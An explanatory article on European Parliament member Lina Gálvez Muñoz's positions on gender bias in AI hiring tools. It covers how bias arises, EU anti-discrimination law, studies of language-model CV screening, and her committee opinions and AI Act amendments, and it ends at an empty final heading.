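# Lina Gálvez Muñoz on gender bias and discrimination in AI systems

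## Who is Lina Gálvez Muñoz, and how can an AI system discriminate against women?

Lina Gálvez Muñoz is a Spanish economic historian and politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. She belongs to the Spanish Socialist party (PSOE) and to the Socialists and Democrats group (S&D) in the Parliament. Since July 2024 she has chaired the Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality (FEMM). She argues that AI can reproduce existing inequality between women and men in automated decisions.

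### Career and offices

Gálvez earned her doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence and became a professor at Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, where she was vice-rector from 2007 to 2012. She was Andalusia's regional minister for research and universities in 2018 and 2019. In June 2023 she became vice-president of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, and chair of its scientific council.

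According to a biography she supplied for the OECD's *Lina Gálvez Muñoz*, in her first term she was a vice-chair of the Parliament's committee on industry, research and energy (ITRE) and also sat on the committees for women's rights and gender equality (FEMM) and employment (EMPL). When all the committees chose new officers in July 2024, she stayed in ITRE as an ordinary member. The 40-member FEMM elected her chair by acclamation on 23 July, according to the European Parliament notice *Lina Gálvez elected Chair of the Women's Rights and Gender Equality Committee*.

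That two-and-a-half-year mandate is nearly over. She appears to have still held the post at the start of December 2026, because FEPS's biography *Lina GÁLVEZ MUÑOZ* names her as chair and lists an event on 1 December. EUmatrix's *European Parliament* puts the mid-term reshuffle of offices in January 2027. Negotiations over the reshuffle, which includes committee posts, have stalled. Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026) reports that S&D and the liberal Renew group suspended their talks with the centre-right EPP on 25 November.

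### How bias gets into a system

A company that receives more applications than its recruiters can read might buy software to score them. The supplier trains the software on earlier applications and their outcomes, which are called the training data. The software identifies features that separate the applicants who got a job from those who did not, gives each feature a weight, and uses the weights to score new CVs. A recruiter then reads the CVs in order, starting with the highest score.

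The tool can show gender bias even though nobody in this story has written a rule about women. Gender bias means systematically treating women and men differently when the task does not justify it.

The most familiar cause is training software on records of past decisions. If managers used to pass over qualified women, the records list those women as unsuccessful applicants. The software cannot distinguish a manager's prejudice from an applicant's lack of skill, so it learns to repeat the managers' decisions. In *Digitalisation and equal rights*, the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, describes US cases in which hiring algorithms learned from a company's own history and put women candidates at a disadvantage. EIGE also worries that such a tool makes old decisions look objective.

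Even perfectly fair managers would not remove the problem, because the data may be thin or wrong. EIGE distinguishes data that do not represent the intended population from data that do not measure what they are supposed to measure. If few women applied for a company's engineering jobs, the software has few examples of women who did well in them and fits its pattern mostly to men. Its scores for women will then tend to be less reliable, though not necessarily lower. A supervisor's rating is an example of the measurement problem, because it records the supervisor's opinion of the work and only indirectly the work itself. Careful records also cannot show how the people the company rejected would have done, so a woman it wrongly turned away never appears in them as a mistake.

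Deleting the column that gives each applicant's sex is of limited help because other data can act as proxies, pieces of information that indirectly indicate sex. Examples include a career break, a spell of part-time work, a women's football team listed among the hobbies, or a first name. If earlier managers marked women down, and women in the file have more career breaks than men, the software will associate breaks with rejection and give lower scores to later applicants who have them, including men. Deleting the column also makes it harder to run a bias audit, a test of the data or the results for unjustified differences between groups, because the company no longer knows which applicants are women.

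Then the company has to decide what the software should predict. It wants good employees, but its records don't measure that directly, so it picks something they do contain, such as who got hired, who received high ratings, who logged the longest hours, or who stayed without interruption. Suppose it picks uninterrupted service. Women take more parental leave than men, so even a flawless prediction will rank women lower on average, whatever the quality of their work. Better data or greater accuracy won't fix this. The bias is easy to miss because the software does well on ordinary tests, even though it is predicting the wrong thing.

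Finally, bias can enter through the people who use the scores. One recruiter treats the ranking as a rough first sort and reads many applications. Another interviews only the top few candidates. A third follows the software when it favours a man and overrules it when it favours a woman. The same program can therefore lead to quite different results in different offices, which a test of the software alone would not detect.

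EIGE also identifies an earlier cause, the make-up of the teams that build these products. It cites research finding that software tends to work best for users who resemble its designers. That research concerns how well a product suits its users, so it does not by itself establish that a mostly male team will build a hiring tool that underrates women. More plausibly, the team's make-up affects the choices already described. A team with no experience of career breaks may not think to ask how the tool handles them.

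Detecting such discrimination is hard, though perhaps not as hard as EIGE suggests. EIGE describes algorithms as black boxes so complex that even full access would not reveal how they reached a result. That description fits large neural networks much better than a simple scoring formula, whose weights anyone can read. An auditor can also test a system without looking inside it, by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or a career break and comparing the scores.

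### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

A hiring tool that picks women at the same rate as the old managers did, from similar applicants, reproduces the managers' bias. If it picks them at a lower rate, it amplifies the bias. A cut-off can cause this without any extra prejudice. For example, managers may have leaned slightly towards men when two applicants were equally good, but still often chosen the woman. Software that has learned this lean gives women slightly lower scores. If the recruiter then interviews strictly from the top of the list, the small difference decides every close case in the man's favour, and women whom the managers would sometimes have chosen are never interviewed.

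Two other mechanisms work more slowly. The company may add its new hires to the training data, so that the next version of the tool learns from a record with even fewer successful women. A supplier may also sell one program to many employers. A woman rejected by one prejudiced recruiter could try another, but she will get the same score from every employer that uses the program.

EIGE gives word embeddings, a technique behind translation and autocomplete, as an example of how machine learning "risks amplifying gender bias". A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which the software calculates from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words that people use in similar ways have similar numbers. Researchers can do arithmetic on these lists to complete analogies. In a 2016 test by Bolukbasi and colleagues that EIGE cites, the system matched man with computing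 and woman with homemaker. This is good evidence that the system reproduced an association in the text. To find out whether the system also amplified it, researchers would need to measure the association in the original text for comparison.

Human recruiters, the usual alternative to hiring tools, also have biases. EIGE accepts that these tools may reduce bias, as long as the people in charge are aware of the risk and keep the tools open to scrutiny.

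### Discrimination, intersectionality and gender mainstreaming

A system can be biased without discriminating against anyone. For example, an autocomplete function that suggests "he" more often than "she" after "doctor" is biased, but nobody loses a job because of it. Algorithmic discrimination is an unlawful or unfair disadvantage to a person or group that results from an automated or AI-assisted decision. For women at work in the EU, whether a disadvantage is unlawful depends mainly on Directive 2006/54/EC, the law on equal treatment of women and men in employment.

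The directive defines direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when an employer treats a person less favourably, on grounds of sex, than it treats, has treated or would treat someone else in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put persons of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other. An employer may still use such a criterion if a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of reaching that aim are appropriate and necessary.

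Deducting points because an applicant marked "female" on a form would plainly be direct discrimination, but such cases are probably rare. Software that deducts points for a career break looks neutral because it treats men and women with breaks the same way, so a claim would normally be for indirect discrimination. The employer might then argue that the job requires recent practice. A court would ask whether it does, and whether a short skills test would have worked as well as a blanket deduction.

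Some criteria that look neutral are so closely tied to sex that the law treats their use as direct discrimination. In the Dekker case of 1990, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer who refuses to hire a woman because she is pregnant discriminates directly, since only women can be refused for that reason. The Court also held that the woman did not have to prove the employer was at fault, which matters a good deal for software because there may be no one who intended the result. Lawyers still argue about how far the reasoning in Dekker extends to programs that can in effect work out an applicant's sex from a combination of innocent details.

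Both definitions compare women with men, which can hide discrimination against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Intersectionality is the idea that sex, ethnicity, class, disability and other grounds combine to produce disadvantages that don't appear when each is considered alone. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989, and one of her examples was a lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The company had long employed white women in its offices and Black men in its factories. The court examined sex and race discrimination separately and declined to consider them together.

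An audit of a hiring tool can go wrong in the same way. Women as a whole may score about as well as men, and applicants with a migrant background about as well as everyone else, while migrant women do badly. The auditor will see this only by checking migrant women as a group, and a small company may have too few of them for a firm conclusion. EU law has been slow to address this kind of discrimination. In the 2016 Parris judgment, the Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination on two grounds combined where neither ground alone amounted to discrimination. The 2023 pay transparency directive does name intersectional discrimination, but only in relation to pay.

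Gender mainstreaming is an approach to policy-making that considers the effects on women and men in every policy, law and budget, at every stage. An anti-discrimination claim usually comes after someone has lost a job or a promotion, whereas officials who practise mainstreaming would ask how a hiring tool treats career breaks while they were still drafting the rules for such tools or deciding whether to pay for one. In health policy, EIGE warns that designing and evaluating AI without gender analysis can leave existing inequalities unnoticed or create new ones. The weakness of mainstreaming is that officials can comply on paper by adding a paragraph about women without changing the policy.

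### Whose view does a parliamentary text express?

Gálvez has put her name to several kinds of documents, and some are better evidence of her views than others. The Parliament's profile of her, *Lina GÁLVEZ*, lists them under separate headings. One includes a March 2026 opinion on the EU's long-term budget, for which she was rapporteur. Another includes a report on the gender pay and pension gap, which she followed as shadow rapporteur. A third covers her contributions to plenary debates.

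The European Parliament's *Meet the chairs of Parliament's committees* explains that committees prepare the Parliament's positions, which all the members then debate and vote on in plenary. When a text concerns several committees, one takes charge and the others may each send it a committee opinion, which is a set of suggestions. The advising committee's rapporteur writes the first draft of the opinion. Other members propose changes, and the rapporteur negotiates compromises with the shadow rapporteurs, who follow the text for the other political groups. Then the advising committee votes. The adopted opinion may include sentences the rapporteur disliked and leave out some she wanted, and the committee in charge can reject all of it.

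The 2020 committee opinion on AI, for which Gálvez was rapporteur, belongs to the committee, as any adopted opinion does. It shows what a majority would accept from a text that she had drafted and steered. Her first draft is better evidence of her own priorities, and comparing it with the adopted version can show what the negotiation removed or added. Her work as a shadow rapporteur reveals less about her priorities because someone else wrote the draft.

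An amendment is a proposal to change particular words, and it carries the names of the members who submit it. An amendment submitted by Gálvez Muñoz alone is fairly direct evidence of the wording she wanted, although members often ask for more than they expect to get. A joint amendment shows that she was willing to sign it, but not who had the idea or chose the words.

Her plenary speeches are in her own words, and the Parliament publishes them verbatim. But they are short, often a minute or two, and a committee chair sometimes speaks for her committee or her group. The essays she signs alone, such as those on *Lina Gálvez Muñoz*, her author page at the online politics and economics magazine Social Europe, are the best source for her personal views because they give her room to explain her reasons. However, she seldom has to decide in an essay what an article of law should say.

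## What does she say AI does to inequality between women and men?

Gálvez argues that AI can leave women worse off in two ways. It can repeat old prejudices in automated decisions, and it can become a source of jobs and authority that women had little part in building. She has not set this out at length in one place, so this account draws mainly on a committee opinion of September 2020, an essay of September 2024 and a speech of January 2026.

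She often speaks about digital policy, but usually not about AI's effect on inequality between women and men. According to English translations of her speeches on the website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts, she told the Parliament on 11 February 2025 that AI would reach every sector of the economy and that Europe should make more of its own chips, but she did not mention women. Her Spanish essay *Regreso al futuro. El gran reseteo* (2026) treats digital power as part of a long history of capitalism. At a hearing in December she spoke about online violence, as Agence Europe reported in *Protecting women against digital violence, imperative for European Union*. She is not hostile to the technology, and said in a December 2025 debate on defence investment that Europe must not delay the uptake of disruptive technologies.

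### Old prejudices in new software

The employment committee (EMPL) adopted its opinion on the ethics of AI on 7 September 2020, with Gálvez as rapporteur. The opinion appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). In paragraph 19, the committee insists that AI must not reinforce gender inequalities by turning "analogue biases and prejudices into digital ones".

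No experiment could refute this demand, but it assumes that people's prejudices pass into software, which researchers can test. The committee is more specific and more even-handed in paragraph 3. It warns of discriminatory recruitment caused by algorithms with a gender, racial or ethnic bias, but grants in the same sentence that AI can help personnel departments in "preventing human bias". The adopted text does not show whether Gálvez proposed that concession or accepted it in negotiation. Two weeks later the civil liberties committee gave a similar warning in its own opinion on the same report, saying that biased datasets could lead to automated discrimination.

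The best-known case fits paragraph 19 closely. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Amazon had trained an experimental tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure the tool would not penalise others, and Amazon gave up the project. Dastin relied on unnamed insiders and the tool was a prototype, so the case shows the mechanism is real but not how common it is.

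Recruiters can now also use general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on a large body of text rather than one employer's files. Researchers have tested such models by swapping the names on CVs, and the results conflict.

Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 real job advertisements. For each one, they asked several mid-sized open models, which anyone can download, whether to call back a man or a woman with equal qualifications. Most of the models favoured the man, especially for better-paid jobs. They also recommended women more often for work that women already dominate, which matches an old stereotype. But the models differed greatly. Ministral chose the woman for 1.4 per cent of the advertisements, and Gemma for 87.3 per cent.

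Other experiments, which include the large commercial models, found a preference for women. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Over 70 professions and 30,800 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and all 22 favoured women overall. They favoured the candidate listed first in the prompt even more strongly, picking that candidate 63.5 per cent of the time.

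An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction. For *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, they had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than men with similar education, experience and skills. The researchers estimate that the biases they found could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

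Bias also depends on the wording of the request. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) took simple prompts under which models had shown little bias and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring women over men and Black over white candidates.

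Nobody has established why these models favour women. Developers train them to avoid sexist answers, and that training may overcorrect.

If that is the cause, the stereotypes in the original text may still surface in other tasks. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) found signs of this when they asked ChatGPT to write CVs for 54 occupations under men's and women's names. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced, and it gave older men higher marks when it rated CVs. A model can therefore favour the woman when two CVs are identical and still give her less experience when it writes the CV itself.

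Swapping names keeps everything else in the CV the same, so it also cannot detect a penalty for career breaks or part-time work, a limitation that bears directly on Gálvez's concerns. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob, Thakur and colleagues (2023) found that several earlier models treated men's and women's names much alike. Some responded differently when a CV mentioned pregnancy, however, so a model that prefers women's names may still disadvantage mothers.

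### Does AI reproduce the bias of recruiters or add to it?

Whether a model's preference for women is a new bias depends on how biased recruiters already were. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. On average, employers contacted men and women at about the same rate, although some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A model that picks the woman 57 per cent of the time has therefore introduced a new bias compared with the average employer, but may have reproduced an old one compared with a company that prefers women. The comparison is rough, because Rozado forced his models to choose between two people, while an employer can contact both or neither.

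Rozado's experiment does show how a selection procedure can magnify a small difference. Women scored only negligibly higher when he asked the models to rate each CV separately, but the models clearly favoured women when they had to choose between two equally good candidates.

There is little evidence that AI amplifies prejudice against women in hiring. The closest comes from Guilbeault and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT portrayed women as younger than men, although they found no systematic age difference between the two in the US workforce. But ChatGPT may only have copied the internet, where the researchers found the same distortion in about 1.4 million images and videos.

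Good evidence also supports the concession in paragraph 3. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment in the technology sector. Women were more likely to finish an application when they knew that AI would assess it. Human evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. In some cases the share of women among the top applicants more than doubled.

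Paragraph 19 therefore describes a real danger, which is greatest where a company trains software on its own past decisions. But the paragraph is wrong as a general description of language models in hiring, because many of the tested models favour women. Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so an employer would need to test the product it buys.

### Women are not one minority among others

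Gálvez explains her view of intersectionality in *Enhancing gender equality to counter the backlash*, an essay of 30 September 2024 that Social Europe published soon after she became chair of FEMM. She accepts that inequalities reinforce one another and that policy must address them together, but she objects to treating women as a "minority group", which she calls a patriarchal trap. She points out that the EU has ten million more women than men, yet its laws sometimes promise particular attention to women, ethnic minorities, LGBTIQ+ people and people with disabilities, as if no woman belonged to the other groups.

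Her deeper objection is that such a list mentions everyone except the white heterosexual man, which makes him the standard and everyone else a departure from it. She thinks this dilutes the inequality between women and men, which exists within every group.

Paragraph 20 of the 2020 opinion contains such a list. The committee wants a wider range of people to develop and use AI, and it names women alongside the young, people of colour and disabled people. Gálvez may have changed her mind in four years, or the wording may have come from colleagues. A law is also hard to draft without lists, because courts need to know whom it protects.

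Her objection is easier to act on in a bias audit. Gálvez does not discuss audits in the essay, but it follows from what she says that an auditor would divide groups such as migrants and disabled people by sex, instead of reporting one result each for women, migrants and disabled people. The auditor would then compare all the resulting groups with one another, not only with white men.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. An average error rate for all women would have hidden much of the problem.

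Black men may be the worst-off group in CV screening. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. They used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. Overall, men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9 per cent of tests and women's names in 11.1 per cent. But in comparisons between Black women and Black men, the women had the advantage far more often. An and colleagues also found that many of their models gave Black men lower scores than white men with comparable qualifications, while women scored higher.

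These findings support Gálvez's claim that inequalities combine, but they fit less well with the idea that inequality between women and men goes in the same direction in every group. Both hiring studies used names to signal race in an American setting, so a European auditor would have to test names and groups that matter in Europe.

Few employers have enough applicants for one kind of job to run this check on real people. Suppose half of all applicants pass a cut-off and the true gap between two groups is three percentage points, the top of the range that An and colleagues estimated. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Four groups, such as women and men with and without a migrant background, would require nearly 18,000 applicants. Tests with invented CVs avoid this problem because researchers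 can produce as many as they like.

Audits of real decisions also require records of who the applicants are. Gálvez has long complained that such data is lacking, though not with AI in mind. She discussed data broken down by sex in a July 2020 FEPS podcast, *Towards a more resilient, progressive Europe through feminist leadership!*, and in EUobserver's *FEMM* (2024) she called for "more disaggregated and gender-sensitive data" in every area of policy.

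### A field built mostly by men

In addition to biased decisions, her case includes the gap between women and men, which persists in all digital technologies and especially in AI, according to recital L of the 2020 opinion. The committee expects this gap to keep the sector on a "male-biased trajectory" for the foreseeable future.

Women make up one in five of the EU's ICT specialists, according to EIGE's *Digital transition*. They make up a third of the EU's researchers, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Research and innovation for the future* (2025), an account of a workshop that Gálvez opened and moderated.

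In the Social Europe essay, she links the gap to women's exclusion from the scientific disciplines as these took shape in the 19th century and much of the 20th. Algorithms, AI and social networks are shaping the future, she writes, in a domain where knowledge brings prestige and authority, and women "cannot be excluded again". She does not explain how the exclusion would affect AI, but her remarks on medicine suggest an answer. She blames gaps in women's health partly on biased research and clinical trials, and criticises the habit of treating men's experience as universal. People who are present when a field sets its standards can build their own assumptions into them, and people who join later have to work with those standards.

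The history is accurate. The French Academy of Sciences turned down Marie Curie for membership in 1911, the year of her second Nobel Prize, and the Royal Society in London elected its first women only in 1945. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because those institutions excluded women by rule or by vote and AI has no comparable rule. Gálvez points to subtler causes, such as a lack of encouragement for girls to study technical subjects and the unequal division of unpaid care. Time won't necessarily close the gap either. Women earned more than a third of US computer science degrees in the mid-1980s, but their share then fell to under a fifth.

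In 2020 the civil liberties committee called for diverse teams to keep bias from being unwittingly "built in", assuming that a male workforce produces software biased against women. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* by having about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's mathematical ability. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions, and the researchers found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining the work of different groups improved the predictions. This is an argument for mixed teams, though a weaker one than the committee's.

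In the essay, Gálvez suggests that men may have gained more than women from NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, because it paid for digital and low-carbon projects in sectors where men hold most of the jobs. Investment in AI could widen the gap in pay and training in the same way, so her argument about exclusion does not depend on biased software.

### Democratic oversight

On 20 January 2026, Gálvez spoke for FEMM in a debate on human rights around the world, which the European Parliament's *Human rights and democracy in the world and the European Union's policy* (2026) lists under that date. In the unofficial translation from Partei des Fortschritts, she demanded "democratic oversight" of AI and digital technologies and wanted Europe to examine how they affect human rights, above all because of "what is happening to women and girls".

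She did not say what was happening to them or mention biased decisions. She may have been thinking of sexual deepfakes. Earlier that month, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused an international outcry by having it produce sexualised images of real women. Such images harm women even when no hiring tool or biased score is involved, and experiments with CVs don't measure that harm. The case for oversight is broader than the case about bias. It rests on a political judgement that elected institutions should be able to examine and correct systems with this much influence over people's lives.

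## What remedies has she proposed?

Gálvez's most concrete proposals on AI concern work. She made them in the employment committee's opinion of September 2020, for which she was rapporteur, and in amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, that she and other Socialists tabled in March 2022. Since becoming chair of FEMM in 2024, she has asked mainly for changes in how the EU's institutions make policy. Her proposals include tests, human review, mixed teams and access to data. None of these texts contains an explicit demand for diverse training data or a bias audit.

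### The employment committee's remedies

The employment committee addressed its opinion to the legal affairs committee, which was preparing to ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, for new legislation. The opinion's remedies were therefore non-binding proposals for duties that the employment committee wanted a later law to impose, and it often did not specify who would have to carry them out. The European Parliament published the opinion with the legal affairs committee's report.

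Paragraph 2 calls for a risk assessment before anyone develops or deploys a system. The assessment would cover fundamental rights, working conditions and social consequences, including "social discrimination". The committee did not say who would carry it out. The obvious candidates are the supplier before development and the employer before deployment. An assessor can't measure a program's scores before it exists but can question the plan, for example if the supplier intends to rank applicants by how long they are expected to work without a break in service.

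Paragraph 4 would give public authorities access to all information about a system's training data, its statistical models and the theory behind it, and to evidence that its results are valid. In practice, the companies that hold this information, mostly suppliers, would have to provide it. A labour inspector could then discover that a hiring tool was trained on CVs sent mainly by men. But the paragraph does not give the inspector the power to require better data, or give rejected applicants and trade unions access to the information.

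Paragraph 8 is the clearest of the remedies because it puts the duty on employers. They would have to tell applicants and workers in writing when they use AI in recruitment or other personnel decisions, and explain how to ask for a person to review and reverse an automated decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gave people some protection in 2020, but only against decisions based solely on automated processing. A company whose recruiter glances at the ranking before rejecting someone can argue that a person made the decision. Paragraph 8 would require written notice whenever AI played a part. The civil liberties committee instead stressed a right to an explanation. That might help a woman understand why the tool gave her a low score, but she could still need a review to get the interview.

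The committee also wanted "regular checks and controls" (paragraph 11) but did not say who would make them or how often. The checks concerned safety and security standards and were meant to prevent erroneous output. That aim is poorly suited to addressing bias, since a tool can be accurate and still put women at a disadvantage.

Certification (paragraph 12) is more promising for equality between women and men, since suppliers would test their products for compliance with fundamental rights. The committee described a system that "would allow businesses to demonstrate" compliance, which sounds voluntary, and it did not say what the tests should measure. In a firmer resolution of October 2020, members of the full Parliament called for compulsory assessment of high-risk technologies, according to Parltrack, a website that republishes the Parliament's records. A national authority would certify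 those that passed. The resolution passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Its rapporteur was Ibán García del Blanco, another Spanish Socialist, so its firmer wording does not show what Gálvez wanted.

Paragraph 20, on including women and other groups in the development and use of AI, does not set a quota or identify anyone who would have to meet one.

Several other remedies are collective. The committee wanted employers to consult workers and their representatives from the start when deciding whether to use AI (paragraph 1), and wanted management and unions in each company to analyse and monitor it together (paragraph 16). Collective monitoring could help detect discrimination because a single rejected applicant cannot see how the tool treated everyone else, while a union with results for the whole workforce might notice that women were losing promotions.

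### From her draft to the vote

Some of the original wording of Gálvez's draft survives in amendments proposed by an opponent, Margarita de la Pisa Carrión, a Spanish member of the nationalist party Vox. Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Margarita DE LA PISA CARRIÓN related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists her amendments with the passages she wanted to change. These passages cover the draft's first six paragraphs.

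The warning about "gender biased algorithms" was almost certainly in the draft from the beginning. The committee added references to racial and ethnic bias and to harm to vulnerable groups. The concession that AI can help personnel departments prevent human bias is not in the same paragraph of the draft, so Gálvez probably accepted it in negotiation.

Other changes strengthened some of her proposals and weakened others. The draft seems to have called for consultation before AI goes into use, and the committee moved this earlier, to the start of the decision. Gálvez had written that AI decisions must be reversible. The adopted version requires this only "where relevant", but adds that the decisions must be accountable and open to challenge. Her call for a legislative framework became a call for a "proportionate" regulatory framework, based on an impact assessment to avoid hampering innovation.

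In the paragraph on consultation, De la Pisa Carrión wanted to replace workers and their representatives with "the social partners", meaning employers' organisations and unions. She also wanted to remove the statement that productivity gains must not benefit only owners and shareholders. The committee rejected both changes. Her proposal on gender bias is less clear, because Parltrack prints deleted and inserted words in one continuous line. She may have meant to replace the whole warning about surveillance and biased algorithms with a vaguer "negative impact on the company and its workers", or only to add that phrase to it. The committee kept the warning and left out her phrase.

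She did have one success, with a proposed new paragraph on humanist knowledge as a protection against the "dehumanisation of society". The adopted opinion warns of "a dehumanised digital future" and calls for a humanist approach to innovation, which may help to explain why she voted for it.

The committee adopted the opinion by 46 votes to 6, with one abstention. Supporters ranged from the Left to Beata Szydło, the former prime minister of Poland's national-conservative government, and all six votes against came from the far-right Identity and Democracy group. This broad support may be one reason the committee so rarely said who must do what.

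Gálvez voted for written notice to applicants, authorities' access to training data, and certification. These measures do not appear in the six draft paragraphs that de la Pisa Carrión amended. They may have appeared later in the draft, or other members may have proposed them.

### Her amendments to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classed AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, so they would have to meet stricter requirements. The industry committee (ITRE), where Gálvez was a vice-chair, then prepared an opinion under Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian conservative. The European Parliament's *Amendments 127* (2022), dated 31 March, contains members' proposed changes to Maydell's draft.

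Gálvez signed at least nineteen of them, all with Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, García del Blanco, Carlos Zorrinho, Robert Hajšel, Romana Jerković and Adriana Maldonado López. Josianne Cutajar joined them on eleven. All eight belonged to the S&D group. Gálvez's name comes first each time, which suggests that she took the lead. But Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists Kumpula-Natri as a shadow rapporteur for the opinion, and she may have done much of the drafting.

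All nineteen amendments concern recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties by themselves.

Many of the amendments are about ethics in general. Gálvez and her co-signatories wanted the Act to rest on ethical principles (amendment 127) and to aim for trustworthy AI (133). They also wanted to make codes of conduct compulsory for all AI systems, including those outside the high-risk category (161), and to let member states add national rules on transparency and human oversight (158).

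Four amendments mention women or gender equality:

- With all seven co-signatories, she added gender equality to the values that manipulative uses of AI violate (163).
- With the same seven, she added a right to gender equality to the passage on AI in schools and training (200).
- Again with all seven, she asked the Commission, member states and companies to promote understanding of AI among citizens of all ages, "including women and girls" (162).
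- With six of them, without Cutajar, she added gender equality to the rights that matter when deciding whether a system is high-risk (194).

The last of these could have had the most effect, because classification decides which systems face strict rules. But the Commission had already listed non-discrimination there, which covers sex discrimination. Gálvez's later objection to general lists of disadvantaged groups suggests why she might still have wanted gender equality listed separately.

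The Commission had already written that AI systems used in hiring may perpetuate discrimination "against women". Gálvez and the seven others kept this wording and added a right for trade unions and workers' representatives. Companies would have to inform them about any AI system at their workplace and give them access to all the documentation the Act requires for it (201). This goes well beyond the 2020 opinion, which let only public authorities see the data and models. Elena Kountoura of the Left group wanted to prohibit AI in recruitment and in the management of workers (202), whereas Gálvez accepted that employers would use it and tried to set conditions.

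Parltrack's *211 Amendments of Adriana MALDONADO LÓPEZ related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes another proposal, which would have expanded the definition of a serious incident to include serious damage to fundamental rights. This could have required companies to report serious discrimination. The list does not name the other signatories, so it is not evidence of Gálvez's position.

Gianna Gancia and Matteo Adinolfi, of Italy's far-right Lega party and the Identity and Democracy group, made one of the most direct statements about women and AI. In a proposed recital (137), they warned that AI can "reinforce stereotypes, sexism and gender discrimination in the labour market". They expected automation to affect women more than men because more women do routine work. They also wanted equal representation in decision-making and support for women who study science and technology. Gálvez could have endorsed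 most of this, even though members of their group had cast all the votes against her opinion in 2020.

The recital would have imposed no duties, and other amendments that Gancia and Adinolfi signed would have loosened the Act. They wanted to leave the technical side of risk management to voluntary industry standards (152). They also wanted to distinguish AI from older methods such as logistic regression, a statistical technique that gives each piece of information a weight (145). A simple CV-scoring tool that used logistic regression might then have fallen outside the Act, even if its weights were biased.

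### Gender mainstreaming since 2024

As chair of FEMM, Gálvez has shifted her focus from rules for companies to how the EU itself works. In a September 2024 essay for Social Europe, she proposed a gender equality task force in each Commission directorate, with specialist staff and coordination at the highest level. The Commission already had a central Task Force for Equality that drew on all its departments, but her plan would put experts inside the departments that write the laws. She suggested recruiting people whom European universities already train in the subject.

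Equality was an official priority of NextGenerationEU, the pandemic recovery fund, but few countries built it into their spending plans. Gálvez concludes from this that gender mainstreaming needs institutions, money, expertise and, above all, political will. She therefore also wants the EU to take account of gender in its long-term budget and to give more resources to EIGE and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

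Officials would also carry out gender-sensitive evaluation, which means checking how a policy has affected women and men. An evaluation of an AI training programme, for example, might show that most places went to men. It would not show whether a hiring tool gives women lower scores, so it cannot replace a bias audit.

She also wants member states and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, to provide statistics broken down by sex. These could help an auditor even though they are not training data, since it is hard to judge whether a hiring tool's data represent women in an occupation without knowing how many women work in it.

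In the essay, she calls gender mainstreaming particularly urgent in the digital sphere and names algorithms and AI, but she does not say what officials should require of an AI system. Six weeks later, she set out much the same programme in *Gender mainstreaming must take place across all legislation* (Gálvez, 2024), written for The Parliament Magazine. She again singled out the digital transition but did not mention AI.

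AI also does not seem to have been prominent in her recommendation for the March 2026 session of the UN Commission on the Status of Women, the main UN body on equality between women and men. She presented the draft to FEMM on 23 September 2025. Agence Europe's *Lina Gálvez's recommendation denounces stereotyped judicial system* describes a text about women's representation and their access to justice, especially in cases of violence.

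All these proposals would bind governments and EU institutions. They could lead to better rules for AI but would not directly require suppliers or employers to do anything.

### Diverse data and bias audits

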